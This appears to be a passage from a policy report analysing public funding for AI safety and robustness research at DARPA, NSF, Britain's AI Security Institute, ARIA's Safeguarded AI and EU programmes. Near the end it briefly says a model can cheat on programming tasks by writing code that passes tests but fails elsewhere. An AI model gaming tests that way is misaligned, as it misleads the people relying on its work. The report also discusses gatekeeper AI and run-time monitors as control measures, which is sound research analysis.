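| Assured Autonomy | 15.70 | 17.52 | 25.55 | 58.77 |
| GARD | – | 6.10 | 17.24 | 23.34 |
| Total | 33.15 | 42.45 | 68.84 | 144.44 |

Defence agencies did not publish details of their AI budgets (Federal Budget IQ, 2019), so the total for AI has to be reconstructed. In *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI*, Konaev, Chahal and colleagues (2020) did this for CSET, the Georgetown research group, by searching the budget books for about a hundred AI terms, such as "machine learning" and "computer vision". DARPA's AI spending for the three years came to $1,586 million when they counted only the individual research components that matched, and $4,200 million when they also counted the whole of any larger budget heading that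 matched. The higher figure includes a lot of research unrelated to AI.

| What counts as assurance | Amount (millions of dollars) | Share of $1,586 million | Share of $4,200 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assured Autonomy and GARD | 82 | 5.2% | 2.0% |
| The same, plus XAI | 144 | 9.1% | 3.4% |
| The same, plus three broader programmes | 220 | 13.8% | 5.2% |

The fairest estimate is probably 9.1 per cent, from the middle row with the smaller total. Someone counting only robustness and safety could reasonably leave out XAI, because a system can produce good explanations and still fail often. Konaev and colleagues include the three broader programmes in the last row in their list of DARPA's research on safe and secure AI. Counting them in full is too generous, because they deal with common sense, learning from fewer labelled examples, and speeding up military processes. The third was also meant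 to help restore movement to patients with damaged nervous systems.

The three assurance programmes' share is higher when measured against a smaller total for AI. Inside Defense reported that DARPA had requested $409 million for AI research in fiscal 2020, and the three programmes would be 16.8 per cent of that. Part of the difference comes from growth in the programmes themselves, whose combined budget had doubled in two years. However, XAI and Assured Autonomy's combined share of the budget project that contained them fell from 48 per cent in 2018 to 32 per cent in the 2020 request, because the rest of the project was growing faster.

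Later years are harder to estimate because DARPA has since regrouped its budget lines. ANSR had $9.6 million in fiscal 2023, $14 million in 2024, $19 million in 2025 and a request for $4 million in 2026, according to Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War* (2025). The report attributed the drop to the regrouping and probably to the programme's approaching end. The 2025 figure is under half a per cent of DARPA's research budget of $4,146 million, as given in the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Federal budget authority for National defense (050) R&D and R&D plant*. But this compares one programme with all of DARPA's research, so it does not show that the safety share has fallen.

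### Counting the word "trust"

Konaev and colleagues also looked beyond DARPA, at research across the US military in the fiscal 2020 budget books. They classed 789 components as related to autonomy and 287 as related to AI. The word "trust" appeared in only 18 of the autonomy components (2.3 per cent) and 11 of the AI components (3.8 per cent). Most of the AI components were also classed as autonomy, so some of the 11 may be among the 18. The researchers were concerned that the military was planning for people and machines to work as teams without studying what makes people trust a machine too little or too much.

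The count is useful for that question but would be a poor measure of safety research. DARPA's description of GARD never uses the word "trust", although the whole programme is about whether the military can rely on machine learning. The description of DARPA's programme to speed up military processes uses "trustworthiness" several times, but mostly about people in interviews and background checks. A search for "trust" that also matched longer words would count this programme and miss GARD.

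Counting components also gives a $2 million study the same weight as a $25 million programme. The descriptions are short, and managers cannot always say publicly what they are working on and may add fashionable words. Konaev and colleagues knew about these problems and decided not to publish a keyword count for safety and security research. They read the descriptions instead and concluded that DARPA led the field, but that most of the military's programmes on AI and autonomy did not mention robustness, reliability or similar qualities. This was a judgement, although experts they consulted, including some at the Pentagon, largely agreed.

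### An enemy, a customer and the public

Military users influenced these programmes mainly through what they would need before using AI in combat. Defense One's *Will Commanders Trust Their New AI Weapons and Tools?* argued that commanders who distrust a system will ignore its advice, so the military will lose the speed the system was meant to provide. Too much trust can also be deadly. Konaev and colleagues cite investigations of the Patriot air-defence system, which shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 partly because of "unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation".

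The contractors' influence is clearest in the choice of test vehicles. In the second phase of HACMS, the researchers redesigned the quadcopter to resemble Boeing's helicopter, giving it two computers and some unverified software. This made the research more realistic, since few manufacturers can replace all their old code. It also meant that outsiders could inspect the quadcopter but not the helicopter, which only researchers with the right connections to Boeing could use. Fisher and colleagues do not describe any contractor changing the programme's security goals.

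DARPA also hoped to change contractors' incentives. If military buyers began to require proofs, companies would have to learn to produce them to win contracts. In terms of the co-funding condition, this would raise a firm's private gain from verification without changing the subsidy. Forecast International thinks DARPA's research on combining neural and symbolic AI fills a gap that companies have left because they have different priorities.

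A military funder has good reasons to worry about enemies first. An enemy who finds a rare weakness can exploit it every time, as with the radar that lost four aircraft. The military also bears the loss when an enemy takes over one of its drones, while an accident may harm people who are neither its soldiers nor its customers. A programme can test whether a weapon will survive an attack without considering whether it should have been used near a town.

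Security and public safety can conflict. The original quadcopter was easy to hijack, and Fisher and colleagues suggest that its manufacturer probably cared more about ensuring that somebody could always control it. That is a safety feature when a hobbyist's own transmitter fails. A drone that accepts commands only from authorised senders is harder for an enemy to hijack, but also harder for a bystander to stop.

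Still, much of this work should help the public. The song that took over the car exploited the same kind of memory error that HACMS removed from the quadcopter. After two researchers remotely disabled a Jeep on a motorway in 2015, the manufacturer had to recall 1.4 million vehicles. Fisher and colleagues hoped that companies that learned to verify military software would apply the same skills to insulin pumps and pacemakers. A method that protects against deliberate attacks will often protect against accidents too, because an attacker can usually imitate an accident.

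The methods apply less well to harms that a correct program can cause, such as treating one group of patients worse than another because its specification does not cover fairness. Fisher and colleagues expected complete proofs to remain too expensive for some products, such as online entertainment, unless regulators, insurers or the courts gave companies a reason to pay for them.

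## The US National Science Foundation and its outside co-funders

The National Science Foundation (NSF) provides 87 per cent of US federal money for basic research in computer science, according to Brookings' *How the National Science Foundation is taking on fairness in AI*. Amazon co-funded NSF's Fairness in AI programme from 2019, and Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, co-funded its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme from 2023. NSF chose the grant winners in both programmes, so the partners probably had most influence earlier, over which calls for proposals NSF issued and what it asked for in them.

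Both programmes were small. The best available count suggests that about 6 per cent of the computing directorate's AI money went mainly to robustness and safety, but that figure is based on only a handful of grants a year.

### What the Federation of American Scientists counted

FAS examined grants from NSF's computing directorate for fiscal years 2018 to 2022. It searched the public award records for nine terms, such as "machine learning" and "NLP", and found about 1,000 grants a year. Many had little to do with AI, because FAS preferred to include too many grants rather than miss some. It then drew 100 at random from each year, read their titles and abstracts, and sorted them by hand. For example, it counted a project to stop a vision system from learning misleading patterns as robustness, and a university computing cluster as general AI capabilities. FAS set aside the grants that were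 not about AI.

| Aim of the research | Share of the directorate's AI money |
|---|---|
| Mainly robustness and safety | about 6% |
| Mainly interpretability | about 2% |
| Mainly fairness | about 2% |
| Mainly privacy | under 1% in 2018, about 5 or 6% in 2022 |
| Mainly any of these four | about 10 to 15% |
| At least partly any of these four | about 18% |

FAS found no overall trend, although government strategies for AI research increasingly emphasised trustworthiness in those years. If privacy research really gained about five percentage points while the total did not change, the other three subjects together must have lost about half their share. FAS found no such decline, so chance probably explains at least part of the rise in privacy research.

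It also estimated that NSF's dedicated programmes on trustworthy AI received around $20 million a year, or 2.5 per cent of the nearly $800 million for all its AI research. But NSF's total includes many projects that apply AI to other sciences. Brookings put research on AI itself at roughly $100 million to $150 million a year, of which $20 million would be 13 to 20 per cent.

### How precise is the 6 per cent?

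If 50 of the 100 grants sampled each year were about AI, and all the grants were the same size, 6 per cent would be three grants. One grant more or fewer would change the estimate by two percentage points.

| Sample | Grants on robustness | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year, 50 AI grants | 3 | 6% | 2 to 16% |
| Five years, 250 AI grants | 15 | 6% | 4 to 10% |
| Five years, allowing for unequal grants | 15 | 6% | 3 to 12% |

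The last row is included because FAS measured shares of money, and grants vary in size. A sample of n unequal grants gives only as much information as n/(1 + k²) equal ones, where k is the standard deviation of grant size divided by its mean. If k is 1, the 250 grants give as much information as 125 equal ones. A single very large award can make the estimate even less reliable. If a year's sample contained 49 grants of $500,000 and one of $20 million, the largest would account for 45 per cent of the money.

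Some of the conclusions still hold. Even with the allowance for unequal grants, pooling the five years puts the share for all four subjects between 8 and 19 per cent, so most of the AI money clearly went elsewhere. Robustness probably received more than fairness or interpretability. With equal grants, the comparison would be 15 grants against 5, and a gap that large would arise by chance only about 4 per cent of the time.

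The claims about change over time are much weaker. If robustness research had really doubled from 4 to 8 per cent, that would have meant two grants in one year's sample and four in another's, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The growth in privacy research amounts to about three extra grants. If three grants were split at random between the 2018 and 2022 samples, all three would fall in 2022 about one time in eight. FAS could not have detected a moderate trend with samples this small, so its finding of "no trend" is not evidence that NSF ignored its own strategy.

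These intervals account only for sampling error. FAS warned that its labels rested on individual judgement, and it could not see aims that applicants had described only in their full proposals.

A better count is feasible. If the directorate makes about 500 AI grants a year, a reader would need to sample about 350 from each of two years to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 6 to 9 per cent. It would make more sense to read them all, perhaps with help from the kind of language models that Silva and Oduro used to sort papers.

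### Fairness in AI, with Amazon

NSF (2019) offered $7.6 million in the first Fairness in AI call, for six to nine projects of up to three years. Amazon provided half of the money, according to Government Technology. NSF and Amazon each paid around $10 million over three rounds. NSF had funded 21 projects by the end of the second round, and Amazon Science's *U.S. National Science Foundation, in collaboration with Amazon* lists 13 more in the third.

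NSF issued the call and its staff ran the programme, but the call set out the aims in the names of both NSF and Amazon and carried Amazon's logo. One aim was AI systems that people would readily accept. Brookings noted this wording and pointed out that large technology companies would gain enormously if the public trusted AI more. It also reported that NSF had deliberately chosen fairness over broader themes such as trustworthiness, so the choice of subject was not Amazon's alone.

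Amazon had no part in choosing the winners. It could not observe the reviews or see the proposals, and NSF told it only such things as how many proposals had arrived and how many had received each rating. Its rights began after the selection:

- Amazon paid its share through its own agreement with each winner, which could be a contract or a gift.
- It could require reports, meetings and site visits.
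- It received a free licence to any inventions, as NSF did.
- Researchers had to release their code under licences that let a company use it in a closed product. NSF ruled out the GPL, a common licence that obliges anyone who distributes a modified version to share the source code, unless both partners agreed to an exception.

Amazon's researchers could advise a project only if the winners consented, and the winners did not have to take the advice.

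The projects dealt with hiring, medicine, education and criminal justice, according to Nextgov's *How NSF and Amazon Are Collectively Tackling Artificial Intelligence-Based Bias* (2021), which covered the second round. One project asked people which kind of fairness they wanted from software that advises judges on bail. Suppose such a program is equally accurate for two groups, and is wrong about 20 of every 100 defendants in each. In group A, 80 people would not reoffend, and the program wrongly flags 5 of them as dangerous (6 per cent). In group B, 50 would not reoffend, and it wrongly flags 15 (30 per cent). A defendant who would not reoffend is therefore nearly five times as likely to stay in jail in group B as in group A. The respondents slightly preferred equal rates of false alarms to equal accuracy.

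None of this is robustness in the engineering sense, although the call also covered statistical methods for detecting bias in systems while they run, which resemble the monitoring DARPA wanted for its drones. In a calculation of safety's share, most of the programme belongs in the wider category of trustworthy AI.

The best-known critic was Yochai Benkler, a law professor at Harvard, who wrote a commentary in *Nature* in May 2019. The Michael Dukakis Institute's *THE INDUSTRY SHAPING THE FUTURE OF AI?* reprints it. Benkler accepted that NSF would use its normal peer review without Amazon's input, but he objected that NSF was lending Amazon "the legitimacy of its process" for 0.03 per cent of what the company spent on research and development in 2018. Amazon paid only half of the $7.6 million, so the actual figure was about half that percentage. He thought the arrangement weakened public research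 as a counterweight to industry-funded research. He also argued that Amazon kept the "contractual, technical and organizational means" to promote the projects that suited it.

Other researchers had objected as soon as the call appeared. Packt Hub reported that Nic Weber of the University of Washington had never seen a company's logo at the head of an NSF call and thought the precedent dangerous. Meredith Whittaker, a prominent critic of the technology industry, wrote incorrectly that Amazon would review applications. VentureBeat described a more accurate concern, that Amazon could negotiate terms with the winners before paying them.

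In AIwire's *NSF Gets Pushback on AI Ethics Research* (2019), NSF replied by pointing to the ban on Amazon's involvement in selection and the rule that results must be open. It also argued that partnerships bring researchers practical problems and speed up the use of their findings. Brookings agreed that NSF had kept its independence, but it is not a disinterested judge, since it discloses that both NSF and Amazon give it money. None of the grant winners Brookings contacted had any concerns about the selection, though winners are the people least likely to complain about it.

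The list of funded projects is better evidence of whether Amazon kept awkward subjects out. One team tested whether large numbers of ordinary users could expose discrimination by an online AI system by pooling data on how it had treated them. A company like Amazon could easily become the target of such an audit, so NSF's decision to fund the project counts against the idea that Amazon excluded such subjects. It does not answer Benkler's point about legitimacy, because Amazon gained legitimacy as soon as NSF published the call, whatever the researchers later found.

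This part of Amazon's private gain did not depend on which projects were chosen, which made it easier for the company to leave the choice to NSF.

Co-funding also makes NSF's records understate spending on fairness. NSF warns in its *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon* that its award records, which FAS used, show only its own part of the money. Adding Amazon's $3.3 million a year to the computing directorate's AI spending in 2021 would raise the share for fairness from about 2 per cent to nearly 3 per cent.

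### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, with Open Philanthropy

The second programme had the same planned total, $20 million, but a smaller outside share. Open Philanthropy records a $5 million grant to NSF for it. NSF planned to spend $10 million in each of fiscal 2023 and 2024. That was a large sum by past standards, since 6 per cent of the directorate's AI money in 2021 would have been about $21 million.

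NSF's 2023 call was unusually narrow. It excluded projects that would make a system safer mainly as a by-product of making it more accurate, which removed the easiest way to relabel ordinary research as safety research. It also excluded defence against adversaries, the subject of DARPA's GARD. A team could therefore study how well a car's camera reads a stop sign with snow on it, but not one that a vandal has put tape on, though FAS would have counted both as robustness.

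Applicants had to back their safety guarantees with evidence and list the conditions under which the guarantees would hold. For example, a team might claim that a delivery robot will not hit a pedestrian more than once in a million crossings, provided that the weather is dry and nobody runs. A reviewer can then ask what happens in the rain. Larger projects, of $800,001 to $1.5 million, also had to experiment on a real learning system. This was more demanding than anything in the European Union's calls for 2020.

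NSF again made the decisions, but the partners saw much more than Amazon had. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, the other charitable partner, could observe the review process and read the proposals, panel summaries and anonymised reviews. They also received information from the project reports. Their money went through NSF, so researchers had no separate contract with them. Their employees could not take part in any proposal.

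| | Fairness in AI | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems |
|---|---|---|
| Deadlines | 2019 to 2021 | 2023 and 2024 |
| Total | about $20 million | $20 million planned |
| Partner's money | about $10 million | $5 million |
| Who chose the winners | NSF | NSF |
| Could the partner see proposals? | No | Yes |
| Partner's own agreement with winners | Yes | No |

In the first round, NSF awarded $10.9 million to 11 projects. Eight were about robots, vehicles, power grids or reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. A Princeton team set out to build a supervisor that watches a robot and intervenes before the robot does something unsafe, much like the run-time monitors in Assured Autonomy. A University of Virginia project aimed to generate rare but realistic traffic situations that make self-driving software fail, and then improve the software. Only two projects were mainly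 about generative AI such as ChatGPT.

Michael Littman of NSF told Federal News Network that the programme tries to apply what engineers have learned from bridges and aircraft to software that keeps changing as it receives new data. The most likely objection is the Distraction Argument, that worrying about extreme future risks takes money from people AI already harms. This has some force against Open Philanthropy's motive, because the grant came under its work on potential risks from advanced AI, but little against the projects themselves, since self-driving cars and power grids can hurt people now.

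### Does a charitable foundation steer as a company does?

Both partners could affect what NSF offered to fund, and a smaller contribution did not necessarily mean less influence. How much public money they redirected depends on what NSF would have done otherwise. If NSF would have spent its share on unrelated AI research, each dollar from Amazon redirected one public dollar, and each dollar from Open Philanthropy redirected three. If NSF would have funded this work anyway, they redirected no public money and only added their own. Nobody outside NSF can tell which case is closer to the truth.

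Open Philanthropy's concerns seem visible in the 2023 call, where NSF listed "competently achieving unintended objectives" among the failures it wanted to prevent. Researchers who worry about advanced AI often describe the danger this way. But the awards went mostly to control engineers and roboticists. Given its concerns, Open Philanthropy would probably have picked more work on generative models, so it does not appear to have steered the selection, though it was allowed to watch. The applicants and reviewers seem to have moved the programme back towards familiar engineering.

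The partners differ more in their interests than in their methods. Amazon had sold face-recognition software to police forces. A finding that such software was too biased for police to use would have reduced Amazon's sales, so the company had a reason to prefer some findings to others. A charitable foundation has no product to protect, but it has a view about which risks matter. If that view is wrong, it will direct money to the wrong problems in good faith.

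Benkler wanted bodies that work on fair and beneficial AI to be publicly funded, peer-reviewed and open to scrutiny by civil society, which would rule out money from both Amazon and Open Philanthropy. His reasons, however, apply mainly to companies, because he objected to firms paying for research on practices at the core of their business. Someone who shares those reasons can consistently accept Open Philanthropy's money and refuse Amazon's, but objecting to any private say in public priorities would mean refusing both and, in this case, giving up perhaps $5 million of safety research.

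### What has happened since 2025

Both dedicated programmes have closed to new applications. When Fairness in AI was ending, one of its directors, Todd Leen, told Brookings that NSF was "not walking away" and would support such research through the computing directorate's general programmes. Brookings warned that the work would no longer have a clear budget line. Money from the safety programme is still being spent. One project, funded by NSF and Open Philanthropy, tests its methods on small self-driving race cars and runs until July 2027.

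NSF's overall budget has been in dispute. In May 2025 the White House asked Congress to reduce it to $3.9 billion, a cut of $4.9 billion, while keeping AI and quantum research at current levels, according to Axios' *Trump budget proposes big cuts to tech and science agencies* (2025). But NSF's detailed request would have cut AI funding in the computing directorate, which pays for most research on how AI works and how it fails, from $342 million in fiscal 2024 to $285 million in 2026, a drop of 17 per cent. It would have raised AI funding in biology, which supports research that uses AI, from $20 million to $50 million.

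Congress rejected the overall cut and kept NSF near its 2025 level, according to George Mason University. Widder (2026), in *IMHO*, found that NSF's research account was the same in fiscal 2026 as in 2024, at $7,176.5 million, but that the agency's six older research directorates, including computing, together lost 16 per cent. The newer technology directorate, which works with industry, grew by 46 per cent. The social sciences directorate, which had co-sponsored Fairness in AI, fell by 40 per cent.

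Fairness research looks the most exposed. The administration has again asked to cut NSF's budget by nearly 55 per cent, to $3.96 billion for fiscal 2027, with AI among the priorities, according to Harvard University's *President Trump Releases FY27 Budget Request* (2026). The request would abolish the social sciences directorate, which CNSF (2026), a coalition that lobbies for NSF's budget, called particularly concerning. NSF also promises in its *FY 2027 Budget Request* to eliminate "woke and weaponized grant programs". That could easily exclude a study of racial bias in bail software, though probably not one of how robots perform in rain.

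The trend in NSF's overall AI spending is less clear. AAU (2026) reported in February that NSF spends about $700 million a year on AI. NSF's own count for fiscal 2021 was $702 million, but Brookings put that year's AI budget at $868 million, the full amount NSF had requested. Before inflation, spending has either stayed level or fallen by nearly a fifth, depending on which total is comparable. Part of the money goes to NSF's AI research institutes, which bring together researchers from several organisations. FAS noted in its count that one of seven new institutes was devoted to trustworthy AI. In 2025 NSF announced $100 million for five new and continuing institutes and their coordinating hub, with subjects including materials discovery, education and collaboration between people and AI.

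An institute's subject is a poor guide to its safety work, though. *SoSBench* (2025), a test of language models' safety in six scientific fields, acknowledges support from an institute on cyber defence and money from NSF, the Department of Homeland Security and IBM.

In *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science*, Stone (2026) announced in September that NSF was merging its calls for proposals into fewer, simpler ones, and that industry would share the cost of some programmes that turn discoveries into products. Under broad calls, safety proposals have to compete with proposals on every other topic. Where firms share the cost, proposals that offer little private gain will be the hardest to support.

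The main new funding for robustness comes through AI Forge, which NSF and DARPA announced in June 2026. It covers interpretability, control of AI systems and robustness against adversaries, which the 2023 call had left out. DARPA told universities that it expects projects of $750,000 to $3 million lasting up to a year (DARPA, 2026), but the earlier programme allowed up to four years. A year is enough time to attack a model and repair it, but it is a short time for developing the theory behind a safety guarantee.

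NSF justifies AI Forge with the standard argument for public funding, that companies neglect many national security problems because solving them brings no immediate commercial return. Yet eight leading AI companies attended the January workshop from which DARPA (2026) drew many of the research challenges. Industry will also join universities and government in a forum that funds, guides and manages the projects, whereas in 2019 NSF did not let Amazon see any proposals.

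## Safety institutes and large computing investments since 2023

Since 2023, several governments have set up small public bodies to study the safety of advanced AI, while planning to spend far more on computing and on getting people to use AI. The British government opened the first of these bodies, the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023. The table compares funding for safety with funding for a larger AI programme in four places.

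| Place | Money for safety | Larger programme | Ratio | Status of the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | £240 million for the institute, 2026–30 | £2 billion for the AI Opportunities Action Plan | 12% | Planned |
| European Union | About €275 million for AI projects related to trust, 2021–27 | About €30 billion for seven AI gigafactories | 0.9% | Estimate against an announcement |
| United States | Up to $10 million for the institute, fiscal 2024 | Over $320 million for the Genesis Mission, December 2025 | 3% | Spending limit against an announcement |
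| India | 205 million rupees for Safe and Trusted AI | 103.7 billion rupees for the IndiaAI Mission | 0.2% | Approved for five years |

Safety funding is part of the larger total in Britain and India but separate from it in the other two places. None of the figures shows actual spending.

### Britain's institute

The AI Security Institute describes itself as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), so it answers to ministers and is not an independent regulator. It tests the most powerful models before their release, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, and it also funds outside research. DSIT (2025) gave the institute its current name in February 2025. The department narrowed what the government meant by safety, saying that the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications and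 would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

In its October 2025 research budget, DSIT (2025) planned £66 million for the institute in 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the next four years. DSIT described the lower amount as enough to maintain current operations, although it is a 9 per cent cut before inflation. The £240 million for those four years comes from the £2 billion for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. The same £2 billion pays for a twentyfold expansion of public computing for AI research and up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit, about twice the institute's funding.

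The 12 per cent share leaves out other public money for AI. UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of British research, committed £1.6 billion to AI over the same four years, according to the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*. Part of this pays for work on DSIT's behalf, so the two totals may overlap. If they don't, the institute's share of the combined £3.6 billion is 6.7 per cent. Some of the £1.6 billion may go to safety research, which would raise the share spent on safety.

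The government added £120 million for the institute in October 2026, as part of the package in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). If the institute spends this over the three financial years from April 2027, its budget will rise from £60 million to £100 million a year. The package as a whole came to £621 million, of which £415 million was for security, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). But most of the security money is for using AI against other dangers:

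- £165 million to detect and counter biological threats
- £70 million for a centre that finds weaknesses in computer systems
- £60 million for cyber defences that use AI agents

A better detector of new viruses would be valuable, but building one would not show whether AI systems are reliable. The institute's £120 million is 19 per cent of the package, and the four security programmes together make up 67 per cent. Adding the whole package to the earlier £2 billion would raise the institute's share only from 12 to about 14 per cent.

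Some of the institute's research measures how fast risks are spreading. The institute found that two recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, matched the hacking abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. These measurements help ministers estimate how long they have to prepare once a closed model acquires a dangerous skill, but they do not make any model safer.

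The Alignment Project comes closer to that aim. It funds research that tries to make AI act as people intend. By February 2026 it had over £27 million for some 60 projects, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. That averages about £450,000 each if the first round uses all the money, and less if some is kept for a second. Researchers also get access to computing, as well as advice from the institute's scientists, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*. In March 2025 the UK government announced that an earlier Challenge Fund offered £5 million for research on misuse and on protecting critical systems from failure.

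In November 2026 the institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

### How Safeguarded AI would prove that a system is safe

Britain's most ambitious attempt to get such proof is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds risky research that others are unlikely to support. The programme began in mid-2024 and is due to finish at the end of 2027, at an average cost of about £17 million a year. In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), Nora Ammann, the programme's director, describes an approach based mainly on a mathematical model, a specification and a proof certificate.

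Suppose an AI system helps to run an electricity grid, which has to stay close to 50 hertz. Engineers first write a model of how the grid behaves. Let x be the difference from 50 hertz. In a very simple model, the AI halves the difference each minute, while changes in demand add a disturbance w:

x(next minute) = 0.5x + w, where w is between −0.05 and 0.05.

Next, they write a safety specification, for example that x must always stay between −0.2 and 0.2 hertz.

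Then someone, or an AI system, has to find a certificate, which is evidence that a computer can check. Here the certificate could be the range from −0.1 to 0.1. The checker has to confirm three facts:

1. The grid starts inside this range.
2. If it is inside the range now, it will still be inside it a minute later. The worst case is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.1, which is just inside.
3. The whole range lies within the limits of the specification.

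If all three hold, the grid will meet the specification for as long as the model is correct, so nobody has to simulate every possible day.

Checking this certificate takes one line of arithmetic, but finding one for a real grid with thousands of generators could be extremely hard. Ammann wants AI systems to do the search. People don't have to trust the AI that found a certificate, because a small, trusted program will reject a bad one. A certificate can be a neural network, as long as the checker can confirm that the network has the required properties.

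The proof can still fail in practice if the model is wrong. If a power station breaks down and w is −0.3, a grid that was at −0.1 drops to −0.35, far outside the limits, although the proof contained no error. Ammann therefore also wants monitors that compare the real system with the model, and backup controllers that can take over.

A more realistic specification would limit the probability of harm. If a large breakdown has a one-in-a-million chance each minute, the chance of at least one in a year is about 41 per cent, because a year has 525,600 minutes. The specification therefore has to state a period as well as a probability. It might also compare the risk with and without the AI. If the grid would break its limits in 60 per cent of years without the AI, 41 per cent is an improvement, but the operator might reasonably reject both. Mathematics cannot determine which risk is acceptable.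 Someone has to choose, and the programme funds research on how the people affected could take part in that choice.

Most of the technical work is on tools. A power grid combines continuous physics, software that works in steps, random weather and perhaps a neural network, and engineers usually describe each in a different mathematical language. ARIA's researchers want one framework that can describe them all. They also want a database that many AI agents can use at once and that accepts a theorem only with a valid proof. Ammann compares the ambition to the relational model of 1970, which became the basis of most modern databases.

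### Why ARIA changed the plan

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme originally aimed to control powerful AI. *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (ARIA, 2024) describes a plan to build a "gatekeeper" AI that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits for a particular job, such as balancing an electricity grid or planning clinical trials. A successful demonstration might persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only behind such gatekeepers.

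The programme had three parts: tools, machine learning and applications. For the machine-learning part, ARIA (2025) planned to give a single £18 million grant, nearly a third of the programme's budget, to an organisation with strong governance and security.

ARIA cancelled that grant in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he would probably not have chosen a winner. Commercial models were improving faster than he had expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the abilities the grant was meant to develop. ARIA moved the £18 million to the tools. It later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity the programme's main application. Ammann became director and Dalrymple stayed as an adviser.

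Stopping a grant that had lost its purpose was good management, and few of the agencies in earlier decades did it so quickly. MITI, for example, kept to its ten-year plan for the Fifth Generation project.

But the programme gave up much of its original goal. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* says progress had disproved the assumption that companies might keep high-risk AI from general release. Ammann adds that early international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now uses AI to make other systems harder to attack. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for connections between power stations, water systems or air traffic centres. It could stop attackers regardless of the AI they used, but it would not limit an AI system working inside the network with permission.

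The new aim has a strong precedent in DARPA's HACMS, whose former leader, Kathleen Fisher, now runs ARIA. Verification was very slow then, and ARIA is betting that AI will make it fast and cheap. A 2026 funding call had one track for building and verifying critical components and another for attacking them, so the results should be seriously tested. ARIA expects to fund only a few projects through its current open call, according to its *Safeguarded AI*.

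The best-described result so far from an application project is preparatory. A team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of those chains and identified promising uses for safeguarded AI. It is now working with companies to build and test products. Asking users what they needed before building products was useful validation work, but it is not yet evidence that the method can guarantee the safety of a working system.

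ARIA plans to release the tools for free, and Dalrymple expects AI companies to use them to train their models. A model can sometimes cheat on ordinary programming tasks by writing code that passes the tests but fails elsewhere. Cheating this way is much harder when the model has to prove that its code works in every case. A company could still prove the wrong property, and Ammann accepts that people will have to check specifications and assumptions with particular care.

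### The EU's gigafactories and the search for its safety money

An AI gigafactory is a computing centre designed around at least 100,000 advanced AI processors, for training the largest models. In February 2025 the European Commission proposed up to five, with a €20 billion fund to support them. By November 2026 the Commission planned seven for about €30 billion, Xinhua reported.

Unless the next EU budget adds money, national governments and companies will have to pay at least 86 per cent of the €30 billion. Under rules adopted in January 2026, the EU can pay at most 17 per cent of each centre's capital cost, according to Warso and Keseru. The rules also limit the EU's total contribution to EuroHPC, the partnership responsible for both the gigafactories and Europe's public supercomputers, to €4.12 billion. If the whole €30 billion is capital cost, 17 per cent would be €5.1 billion, which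 exceeds that limit. As of April 2026, the planned fund had no final structure and had raised no private capital.

Spending on safety is harder to find. Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme for 2021 to 2027, has a total budget of €95.5 billion but no separate line for AI. Warso and Baumgartner (2025), in *Putting money where your mouth is*, tried to fill part of this gap by sorting projects by keyword. They used data from September 2024, when the programme had allocated €36.8 billion. Only 3.93 per cent of the AI projects were also related to trust. Many calls mentioned trustworthy AI, but Warso and Baumgartner thought these mentions worked "more as add-ons that check boxes".

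Their figure is a share of projects, so converting it to money requires assuming that trust projects are about as large as other AI projects. It also requires assuming that the Commission keeps to its plan of investing at least €1 billion a year in AI through Horizon Europe and Digital Europe, which mainly supports the use of technology. That gives €39 million a year, or €275 million over seven years. The seven-year total is 0.9 per cent of the gigafactories' announced cost and 6.7 per cent of the €4.12 billion limit. As with the count of the word "trust" in US military budgets, a keyword search can miss robustness research that never mentions trust.

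Warso and Keseru found that the way the EU manages its money determines how much the public can learn about where it goes. Suppose three companies each want €1 million to test warehouse robots. If the first gets a Horizon Europe grant, the public can look up the project, the amount and usually the results. If the second gets its money from a regional development fund, somebody would have to find the project by reading descriptions, because the fund's spending categories do not include AI. If the third borrows from a bank that the European Investment Bank supports, the public can learn the bank's name but not the company's.

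Funding announcements make the totals even less certain. In 2018 the European Commission set a target of €1 billion a year for AI from 2021, and in 2026 it presented the same figure, from the same programmes, as a new milestone. Companies and investors have pledged €150 billion of the €200 billion that the Commission aims to mobilise for AI, but there are no published details of how they will distribute it.

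With the pledge, the companies also asked the EU to postpone the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems and general-purpose models by two years. Such a delay could reduce safety work because it weakens one of the main commercial reasons to pay for safety tests. The Commission has since proposed longer deadlines, though the pledge may not have been the cause, since the Commission was also responding to a wider campaign for less regulation.

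### The American and Indian budgets

The US counterpart to Britain's institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. It was called the AI Safety Institute until the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. Congress allowed NIST to spend up to $10 million on it in fiscal 2024. The same amount would pay for 3 to 13 projects under AI Forge, the robustness programme that NSF and DARPA announced in 2026.

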